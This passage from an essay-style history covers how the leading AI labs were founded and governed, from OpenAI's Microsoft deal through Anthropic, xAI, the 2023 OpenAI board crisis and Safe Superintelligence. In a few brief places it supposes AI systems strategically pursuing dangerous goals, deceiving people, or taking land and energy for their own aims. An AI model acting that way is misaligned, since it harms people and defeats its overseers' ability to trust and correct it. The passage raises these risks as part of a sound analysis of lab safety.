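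OpenAI had been much warier of Microsoft in 2016. That September, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that it promote Microsoft's tools. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous and insisted that either side be able to leave at any time. Microsoft agreed and dropped the promotion requirement. By 2019 OpenAI needed so much computing that it agreed to depend on a single supplier.

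### Control and dependence

DeepMind's founders wanted nonprofit-style control over an existing business, while OpenAI's founders put a new business under an existing nonprofit.

| | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position in 2015 | Company owned by Google | Nonprofit without an owner |
| What the founders sought | A board that Alphabet could not overrule | Investment without giving up the nonprofit's control |
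| Who had to agree | An owner that already had control | Investors who did not yet have any |
| Funding | $15 billion over ten years, in terms that collapsed | $1 billion from Microsoft |
| Outcome by 2021 | Google remained in control | The nonprofit's board remained in control |

OpenAI had an easier task than DeepMind because it could set its terms before investors had any power, and investors who disliked those terms could put their money elsewhere. DeepMind was asking Alphabet to give up control it had already bought. Founders who want to bind a lab to safeguards are therefore better off doing so before they take investment, as OpenAI did.

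But OpenAI's board had secured only the legal right to refuse its investors. If it used that right even once, it might find nobody willing to pay for the next, larger computer. Employees also had a financial stake in the company's success, so they had a reason to side with investors. Neither problem would show up until the board made a decision that cost people a lot of money.

The founders' reply is that a lab without capital would have had no influence. If Sutskever was right about hardware, a perfectly governed OpenAI with only 600 chips would never have built anything that needed its board's protection, and Google would have led without it. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had seen "no alternative" to the capped-profit company, given how much capital OpenAI needed and its aim of giving AGI to humanity. Musk's emails support much of this argument. He had demanded billions of dollars a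 year, thought OpenAI would be irrelevant without them, and preferred to put it inside Tesla, which had ordinary shareholders.

This reply is strong if OpenAI's purpose was to be a counterweight to Google, but weaker if it was to make AI safer. A lab with $150 million a year could have studied existing models and published safety methods for everyone, though it would have fallen behind as the largest models grew. Some of OpenAI's senior researchers accepted the need for large models but lost confidence in how the company was run, and at the end of 2020 they began leaving to found Anthropic.

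## Anthropic and the case for a careful lab at the frontier, 2020–2024

The people who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 had built its largest models, so they had no objection to very large models. Dario Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that learn by predicting the next word in a text. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls spending about five years at OpenAI, the last couple as vice-president of research. He thinks that he and Ilya Sutskever probably set its research direction.

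Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had seven founders or eight. The longer list consists of Amodei and his sister Daniela; Jack Clark, who had run policy at OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked there part time; Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks; and the researchers Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann.

### Why they left

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving for a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they had not left over objections to the Microsoft deal or to selling AI at all, though many people had concluded that they had. He said that OpenAI had argued a lot about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal, but that his group had built GPT-3 and he had helped to commercialise it.

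Amodei said he had wanted a way of building powerful AI that was "cautious, straightforward, honest", and in which safety was more than a recruiting pitch. Sutskever had defended OpenAI's openness in 2016 partly as a recruiting tool, so the worry had some basis. Amodei was blunter with Bloomberg in 2026, asking why anyone would argue with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

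The journalist Karen Hao gives a fuller account in her book *Empire of AI*. She interviewed OpenAI's leaders and scientists, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members that Sam Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. She writes that the Amodeis told people around them that his tactics were "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". She accepts that the two sides disagreed about safety, but thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed.

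Hao and Amodei agree that the quarrel was mostly about how Altman ran the company, but they disagree about the motives. Those are hard to separate, because someone who thinks an untrustworthy person is building a dangerous technology has a safety reason to want control. The public record may be incomplete. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' safety practices, reported that Anthropic's founders and OpenAI seem to have agreed not to disparage each other.

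The founders also felt they had to leave quickly. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training the best models would keep going "up and up and up", so a group that wanted to build them was "on a clock". If they had stayed another year to argue with Altman, they might not have been able to afford to compete with him.

DeepMind's founders had worried about a field of competing teams, and OpenAI's founders had worried about Google. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, a lab that had also started from a fear of dangerous AI. In 2020 OpenAI still had a nonprofit board in control, a cap on profits and a published promise to stop competing if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first. Anthropic's founders knew the company well, and these safeguards did not reassure them enough to stay. Their departure suggests that written safeguards offer little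 protection if the person running the lab is not trustworthy, and this applies to Anthropic too.

### What scaling predicts and what it leaves open

In March 2023, Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety*, which began with the claim that rapid AI progress is predictable. AI improves with more data, more computing power and better algorithms, and in the mid-2010s some of the founders noticed that the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold every year. At that rate, it doubles about every 3.6 months, while under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

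Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and colleagues measured the effect in a paper of January 2020. They found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as computing power C rises:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), as long as the model and its training data grow too. Amodei compares the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one runs out. He guesses that small networks learn only the most common patterns in language, such as basic grammar, and that larger ones also learn rarer patterns, such as how a paragraph fits together. He calls this explanation "pure speculation".

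The company thought this growth could continue because training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. It also pointed out that logical reasoning and handling images as well as text had looked like possible barriers in 2019 but had since been overcome. It acknowledged that its view could be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased it. Amodei later said, in the 2024 interview, that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, had risen from 3 or 4 per cent to about 50 per cent in ten months.

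The formula predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do. Anthropic wrote that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly and unpredictably. This strengthens its case for frontier research, because if researchers know a more capable system is coming but can't tell from smaller ones what it will do, they have a good reason to want early access to it. But somebody has to build the system before anyone can study it.

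Anthropic also claimed that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. A system might pursue dangerous goals strategically, or make an innocent mistake when a great deal was at stake. Amodei has put the chance of things going wrong at maybe 10 or 20 per cent.

Anthropic concluded that safety researchers should learn by experiment, and that many of the experiments required frontier models. It saw some value in theory but thought people working "from the armchair alone" could spend years on problems that never arise and miss real ones. Shane Legg of DeepMind had said something similar in 2011, when he had no large models to experiment on.

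The company divided its research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general.
- Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to behave well.
- Alignment science tests whether those methods work and looks for hidden problems.

Research into training models to behave well can also speed up the race. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Amodei had worked on the method at OpenAI, and it helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledged a debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research and answered that it was, because later safety methods built on it. That is a fair point, but the same research can make everybody's models both safer and more profitable, and Anthropic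 has to count both effects when it estimates how much good it does.

### The race to the top

Amodei also hopes Anthropic will make other labs safer by giving them good practices to copy, which he calls a "race to the top". In a race to the bottom, it does not matter who wins, because everyone loses if the winner's AI is dangerous. He argues that who wins also stops mattering if all the companies have adopted each other's safety practices.

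Amodei's main example is Olah's field, mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. One hope is that researchers could use it to detect when a model is trying to deceive someone. Anthropic funded this research for three or four years without any commercial use for it and published the results. Job candidates liked it, and when they joined Anthropic, Amodei told them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. He says other companies then set up interpretability teams, partly because the work inspired them and partly because they did not want to look less responsible. As a result, Anthropic lost an advantage in hiring and had to find something new to offer.

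Amodei gives OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as another example. Anthropic was already training its models to follow written principles, and he says it could learn from parts of OpenAI's document in turn. But similar practices at two companies don't prove that one copied the other, and the later evidence on copying is mixed.

This theory also explains why Amodei thinks leaving did more good than staying. He describes Anthropic as "a clean experiment". He says that arguing with a boss who has a different vision is usually unproductive, but that a successful competitor can take customers and recruits from the old company until it changes its behaviour.

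Companies have a reason to copy a safety practice if the goodwill it brings is worth more than it costs. A small interpretability team might easily attract enough recruits to justify its cost. Delaying a model for six months costs far more, and a competitor that doesn't delay can win customers in the meantime. So the race to the top works best for inexpensive, attractive practices and gives competitors little reason to copy a long delay. Amodei partly concedes this. He told Fridman that without oversight of the industry there was "no guarantee" that companies would do the right thing, and he called for regulation aimed narrowly at the most serious risks.

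Under this theory, Anthropic also has a safety reason to succeed commercially, because few companies will copy a failing lab. Amodei said a lab must keep "its position in the ecosystem" for its example to matter. This makes it hard for Anthropic to promise to stay behind other labs.

### The dispute over advancing the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early backers thought it had promised not to advance the frontier. Its published wording was narrower. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Neither statement rules out releasing the best model on the market.

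Early on, people at Anthropic said in informal settings that the company should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", without "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than other organisations' models.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued early for the importance of scale, spoke with Amodei in late October 2022. As he recalled the conversation, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, letting somebody else raise the standard before it caught up. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic whom Altman had once proposed for OpenAI's board, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, another early investor and an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, reportedly got the same impression.

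For a while Anthropic behaved as they expected. It held back the first Claude for about a year, until March 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was already out. The first two versions of Claude were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, though in 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) wrote that it could read a novel in under a minute.

In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published *Core views*, TechCrunch obtained a presentation the company had made to investors. Anthropic said it wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and that it expected to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months. Investors were very unlikely to pay for a model that Anthropic kept only for research.

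Holding Claude back may not have slowed OpenAI. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours about a chatbot from Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If those rumours sped up the launch, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI without releasing anything.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. It said that the model beat its peers on most of the common tests and that it was pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities". Critics asked what had happened to the company's earlier restraint. Some employees answered that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, although it might have been trying to do so a couple of years earlier.

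Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more useful answer that month. He said the company had once tried to think carefully about when to release models, but now relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". The policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, requires stronger protections for more capable models.

Waiting for others to go first limits the pressure Anthropic puts on its competitors, while the RSP limits the danger from Anthropic's own models. A company could follow the RSP perfectly and still make its competitors hurry by releasing the best model in the world. When Anthropic stopped waiting, it gave up the part of its early restraint that dealt directly with the race.

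Opus probably did not change the race much by itself, because GPT-4 was already a year old and OpenAI and Google were working on new models. How Anthropic handled its change of plans is a bigger problem. Several well-informed people, including at least two who represented investors, had formed a similar belief from talking to its chief executive. Even if he never made a firm promise, Anthropic should have told them clearly, before it released the model, that its plans had changed.

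### The founders' part in starting the race

Critics also say that Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now want to make safer. Hao reports that after GPT-2, Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, but recognised that they might also worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about. He concluded that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible to gain a lead, but not release them immediately.

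Amodei wanted to train a single model on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Many of his colleagues were skeptical, and some thought that growing in smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. The result, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2.

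This was Hassabis's plan on a smaller scale, but OpenAI soon gave up much of its lead by publishing a description of GPT-3 in 2020 and selling access to the model. Hao writes that DeepMind then put more resources into language models, while researchers at Google and Facebook pressed their managers to do the same. She also argues that no other company would have spent so much on the approach so early. Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT frightened them, and Chinese investors waited for evidence that such models could make money. If she is right, Amodei's group made the race start earlier, perhaps by years.

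One of the founders' replies is that the discovery was coming anyway. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sutskever may have seen the importance of scale before he did, and that a few others reached similar views at around the same time. He also had a safety reason for wanting a better model. His team was developing RLHF, and he told Hao in 2019 that people needed a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

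Another defence comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's oversight trust. He recalled an argument at OpenAI about a "hardware overhang". If researchers delay building large models while chips keep improving, somebody can later use all those chips at once and make a sudden, disruptive jump. In hindsight, Christiano thinks that the effect was real and that avoiding it was worth more than the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that large models also increase demand for chips, so manufacturers build more chips and the overhang may not shrink.

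Amodei's own description of the discovery weakens the claim that it was inevitable. He told Fridman that a "single digit number of people" had driven the whole field forward by realising what scale could do, and that the experiments were so simple that anyone could have done them if told they were important. His group made that importance widely known by publishing the scaling laws and GPT-3.

This is a serious criticism of what the founders did at OpenAI, but a weaker one of their decision to start Anthropic, because the method was public by 2021 and they could not have withdrawn it by staying out. It still gives reason to doubt their judgment about the race, since they had expected to build a lead and then control what happened to it. They could reply that they lost control because Altman made the final decisions, and that they founded Anthropic to make those decisions themselves.

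### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the same legal form Musk's wealth manager had registered for OpenAI in 2017. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called Anthropic "mission-first" at a Council event, but the law does not automatically put the mission ahead of the other interests.

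This form gives directors some protection if they sacrifice profit for safety, but does not require them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, so the public cannot enforce that duty. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Critics point out that this wording assumes the company will develop AI, and that its founding documents contain nothing like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. The word "responsibly" would let its directors choose to stop development if safety turned out to be unsolvable, but would not require them to.

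Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in September 2023, to give people other than investors power over the board. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some directors. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and it was to gain the right to elect a majority in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money. The trust was meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

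Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a profitable model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves, but once they have chosen three of the five directors, those three can outvote the other two, and the trustees can replace any who refuse to act. Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's in 2019, set up their arrangement while they still had the bargaining power to do so.

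A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but investors could also use it against trustees who cost them too much money. Critics suspect that other, unpublished agreements with investors may keep the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. Without seeing those agreements, outsiders cannot tell how much power the trust would have in a crisis.

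The trust's early choices did not settle these doubts. By mid-2025 it had picked two directors: Jay Kreps, who had built a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic emphasised their experience of building large businesses, and neither was known for work on catastrophic risk. Two of the original trustees had left, and for a long time the trust had fewer than five members. Experienced executives may be better than safety researchers at questioning a chief executive, but may also be more sympathetic to the needs of a growing company.

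Amodei doesn't claim that these arrangements guarantee good behaviour. He told Fridman that the people who run Anthropic, himself included, are imperfect, and so are the board and the trust that oversee them. He said this was no reason to give up, because some organisations are still better than others. McCandlish has written that ordinary corporate practice "won't cut it when the stakes are this high", and asked outsiders to keep pressuring Anthropic and its competitors.

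The founders have also acknowledged that investors can influence the company without votes. In 2025, after Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Amazon and others, Amodei wrote to staff about taking money from Gulf states. He admitted that the hope of further investment could give such investors "some soft power". He proposed that Anthropic take what it could get without making concessions and then "hold firm if they ask". The trust has a part in that plan only if the directors it elects are willing to turn the money down.

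## xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the labs that followed, 2023–2026

When Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In 2023 he started his own lab, xAI, to catch up with the leading labs, and in the same month he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful models. Ilya Sutskever, who had resisted Musk's attempt to control OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He hoped to avoid competing for customers, so SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

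### Musk's pause and Musk's lab

The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the labs refused, but no large lab paused.

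Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of twelve, mostly from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. He said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. In April he had told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI. Altman had made much the same argument to him in 2015, when Google was the only company they wanted to beat.

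Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, two weeks before the letter, so he didn't join the race only after failing to stop it. That is not necessarily hypocritical, since a government can propose a disarmament treaty while building missiles in case nobody signs. But a pause would also have helped xAI, which had no model yet and could have spent the six months hiring and buying chips while OpenAI paused. Complying with the letter would not have delayed xAI's first chatbot, Grok, which came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4.

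When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he had a stronger case than Altman had in 2015 that advanced AI would be built anyway. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all training large models, and his staying out would hardly have stopped them. But their competition also made xAI less useful as a counterweight, because it already kept any one of them from holding advanced AI alone. xAI could still add greater care, and for that Musk relied on the character of the AI itself.

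He argued that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to how people treat chimpanzees. Humans could hunt them all down, he said, but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats.

The comparison is not very comforting, since wild chimpanzees are endangered and scientists spent decades experimenting on captive ones out of curiosity. Someone can find you interesting without caring about your welfare. A curious AI might learn what it wanted about people and move on, or decide to use the same land and energy for something more interesting. Musk also needed a way to give a powerful AI this aim and confirm that the AI had adopted it, which is the alignment problem again. If his engineers could do that reliably, they could make the AI care about people directly.

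Musk can reply that truth-seeking is a simpler aim than a long list of human values and harder for a company's politics to distort. He worried that developers were training AI to give acceptable answers instead of true ones. He has a point, because people can supervise an honest system much more easily than one that has learned to deceive them. But an AI could report its plans truthfully and still carry out harmful ones. xAI named an adviser with a background in catastrophic risk, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. But Musk offered no rule or board that could make the company slow down, and its later safety record has drawn heavy criticism.

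### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's 2019 structure gave its nonprofit board the legal right to overrule investors and managers. Three directors, including Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, left the board during 2023, which then consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, in the first serious test of the board's right to overrule managers, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Brockman resigned the same day.

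Sutskever had helped prepare the case against Altman. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and other documents for the board, accusing Altman of misleading executives and directors, particularly about safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, shared some of the concerns and became interim chief executive. Toner later said that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

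As with Anthropic's founders, it is hard to separate personal motives from concerns about dangerous AI in this dispute. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati two days later, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Altman had also reduced Sutskever's role in October, which gave Sutskever a personal grievance. Business Insider attributed the splits at AI labs partly to clashes between big personalities, and this split fits that description.

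The board also approached Anthropic about a merger that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies, but he declined. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, that he had been very unhappy about the idea and that other directors were more supportive. In the race models, combining two leading teams generally lowers the risk, and OpenAI's charter promised to help a safety-conscious competitor under some conditions. Yet Sutskever, who thought Altman unfit to run OpenAI, did not want former colleagues who had left over similar complaints to take it over. Amodei also had reasons to be wary of joining a company whose staff were in revolt.

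By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman and his colleagues a new research team, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was at risk. Sutskever signed the letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman returned on 22 November with a mostly new board that did not include Sutskever.

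OpenAI's directors had legal authority but could not keep the staff. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, the same people would have built the same AI for an ordinary company, and the nonprofit would have controlled a lab with almost no employees. Toner and her colleagues could have accepted that outcome and slowed the work for a while. But OpenAI's founders had designed the board to control a working lab, and it could not do that when the employees could all leave for Microsoft.

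### One goal and one product

Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week as Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him. According to TIME, he expressed confidence that OpenAI under Altman would make AGI safe and beneficial. Five weeks later he announced a competitor, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). That confidence would have made SSI much less necessary, so he may just have been polite to his former colleagues.

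Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple. In their statement, the founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They wrote that their business model insulated safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", so that they could "scale in peace". Sutskever told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, that the company "will not do anything else" until it had that product.

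This plan removes several pressures that Sutskever had seen at OpenAI. A company without customers has no launch dates and no sales staff to side with a chief executive who wants to release something. It also gives competitors no chatbot to match. This limits a lab's effect on the race more than any other founding safeguard so far, though SSI still competes for researchers and chips.

The founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". If safety research stalled for a year, a lab that kept this promise would have to hold back its models for a year.

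To check SSI's promise to keep safety ahead, an outsider would need to know how capable its strongest internal model is and how capable a model it can reliably control. Safety is ahead only while SSI can reliably control a more capable model than its strongest one. The outsider would also want to know what SSI did when that margin narrowed, such as whether it postponed a training run. It may be impossible to measure whether SSI can control a system more intelligent than its testers, so SSI itself could be wrong about whether safety is ahead.

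SSI has published almost nothing that would help. It released no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement. SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to put their phones in a container that blocks signals. Secrecy addresses Scott Alexander's 2015 concern about OpenAI, that dangerous methods would reach careless people. But users and independent testers can check a commercial lab's released models for faults, and SSI has given them nothing to check.

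Sutskever told Bloomberg that by safe he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the industry's term for dealing with abuse and offensive content. The comparison conveys how serious he thinks the danger is, but a nuclear plant needs a licence and must admit independent inspectors. In their statement, SSI's founders did not name an outside inspector or a threshold at which they would stop.

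### Investors, second thoughts and a possible first model

SSI had raised $1 billion by September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. In the spring of 2025 it raised about $2 billion more, at a valuation of $30 billion according to JNS and $32 billion according to others. SSI had no revenue and 20 employees, so the lower valuation was $1.5 billion per employee.

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left that summer to join Meta's superintelligence lab, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The three founders had promised in their founding statement to focus on safe superintelligence "and nothing else". SSI did not need customers because its investors were patient, but a large commercial developer still hired one of the founders about a year after that promise.

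In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence's plan to release nothing before superintelligence might change. If superintelligence took a long time, the company might need to release something sooner. He guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. He had also come to think that people cannot really imagine powerful AI until they see it, so gradual release would help governments and companies prepare. Engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, and he doubted that they could make AI safe purely by thinking about it in advance.

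This brought him closer to Anthropic's founders, who had argued that a lab must learn from real systems and put its research into products. Changing his mind in response to the evidence was reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold SSI to. They could check the promise of "no product before superintelligence" for themselves, but they must rely on the company's own judgment about whether "safety always remains ahead".

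Sutskever, who had decided in 2017 that OpenAI needed far more chips, changed his view of hardware again. According to 机器之心, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. On 27 July 2026, however, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would help the lab increase its computing power tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. These positions are compatible if SSI spent two years finding an idea and now wants to test it on a large computer. But the investment suggests that even a research lab without products eventually needs the kind of funding that made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft.

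Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. NVIDIA did not disclose the size of its investment, but press reports put it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7 billion, perhaps because it leaves out the first billion. Globes also expects SSI to repay NVIDIA by buying its processors, in which case NVIDIA would profit from SSI's growth whatever happens to safety.

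NVIDIA said it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, so SSI can show its work to outsiders without publishing it. It could give independent safety evaluators the same access under the same secrecy, and they could report, without revealing its methods, whether they believed its safety work was ahead of its capabilities.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company would release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, wrote that he had tried an unnamed model and that it would be the year's most important release. Many readers assumed it was SSI's. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, the commercial pressure he had hoped to escape. No launch had been reported by late October. In its July announcement with NVIDIA, its latest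 official description of itself, SSI still named safe superintelligence as its only product. Releasing an ordinary model first would break the company's 2024 promise, but Sutskever has already given reasons for doing so.

The rumoured model is supposed to keep learning after training by updating its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Some experts told Globes that this should make it safer, but it would also make it harder to test. Evaluators normally test a model with fixed weights and assume that users will get the same one. If the model keeps changing, its behaviour a month later may differ from what they approved.

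### How many labs really start over safety

People don't usually leave a large AI company because they fear what it is building, though Anthropic, xAI and SSI can give that impression. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", the press's name for new research-first AI companies, founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. At least 19 therefore had no commercial product, so SSI's lack of one is not in itself a sign of unusual caution.

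Singh names two of the 29, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded in 2025. Labs can be sorted by why they were founded only if the reasons are public. The table covers ten labs founded since 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta and wanted to build broadly capable AI. It leaves out companies that make only image models or other specialised models.

Founders in the first group publicly cited the danger of advanced AI as a reason for starting their lab or for how they designed it. Founders in the second group had another main purpose but promised some safety work. Those in the third group said little or nothing about danger when explaining why they started their lab. The grouping is based on what founders said around the launch, not on what they did later.

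| Lab | Launched | Founders came from | Main reason given | Role of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | More careful development at the frontier | Stated reason |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI (Musk) | A curious AI that would value humanity | Stated reason |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | Safe superintelligence without product pressure | Stated reason |
| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind | A personal AI for everyone | Mentioned |
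| Reflection | 2024 | DeepMind | Coding agents, later open frontier models | Mentioned |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | AI that people can understand and customise | Mentioned |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | Getting chatbots to the public sooner | Little or none |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Open models and a European competitor | Little or none |
| H | 2024 | DeepMind | AI agents that carry out tasks | Little or none |
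| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | Research on how machines learn | Little or none |

Three of the ten labs gave safety as a reason, though the count could be between two and four depending on how two borderline cases are classified. xAI's official purpose was to understand the universe, and it is included only because Musk explained that purpose as a safety measure. Inflection is not included but could be, because its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman published a book in 2023 about containing dangerous technologies.

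Some founders left their employers for reasons other than fear of AI. Character.AI's founders had nearly the opposite motive to Anthropic's. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google because it was too cautious to release the chatbot they had built. David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, was pursuing deep questions about intelligence and learning with no obvious product in view, according to *AI is going back to the lab*.

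All three labs in the first group are OpenAI offshoots, and Thinking Machines is the only one of the four offshoots outside it. None of the six labs from Google, DeepMind or Meta gave safety as its reason. The chance that three labs picked at random from the ten would all be OpenAI offshoots is 1 in 30. The sample is too small and hand-picked to prove much, but it suggests that splits over safety happen mostly at OpenAI. Its founders had recruited people by promising to be careful, so those people could accuse the company of breaking that promise. Several of them also no longer trusted Altman.

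Safety looks more important when measured by money raised than by number of labs. If The Economist's $23 billion includes all of SSI's reported $8 billion, SSI, which gives safety as its reason, has about 35 per cent of the money but is 3 per cent of the labs. *The rise of the NeoLab*, an account by the investor Radical Ventures, uses a broader count of more than 40 neolabs that raised $40 billion over three years, which would make SSI's share about 20 per cent. Investors may have been paying for Sutskever's reputation more than for his caution, but his promise to delay every product did not deter them.

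Founders who start a lab may not stay independent of the companies they left. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Google paid to bring Shazeer back the same year. Fortune (2026) reported in January that researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, some of them for OpenAI, and that new labs were struggling to compete with established ones. In October, thezvi noted in *AI #190* that Nvidia was to buy Reflection. This is a serious risk for a lab founded over safety, because its researchers and discoveries may end up with the people its founders distrusted.

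Most people who leave these labs do not start their own. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 well-known researchers were leaving DeepMind in large numbers, many of them going straight to OpenAI or Anthropic.

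## Founding a rival or warning the public, 2023–2026

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers who thought their employer was building something dangerous have resigned and told the public why. Most of them agree with the labs' founders that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and disagree mainly about what to do next. Their record gives some idea of what Anthropic's founders might have achieved if they had left OpenAI without starting a company.

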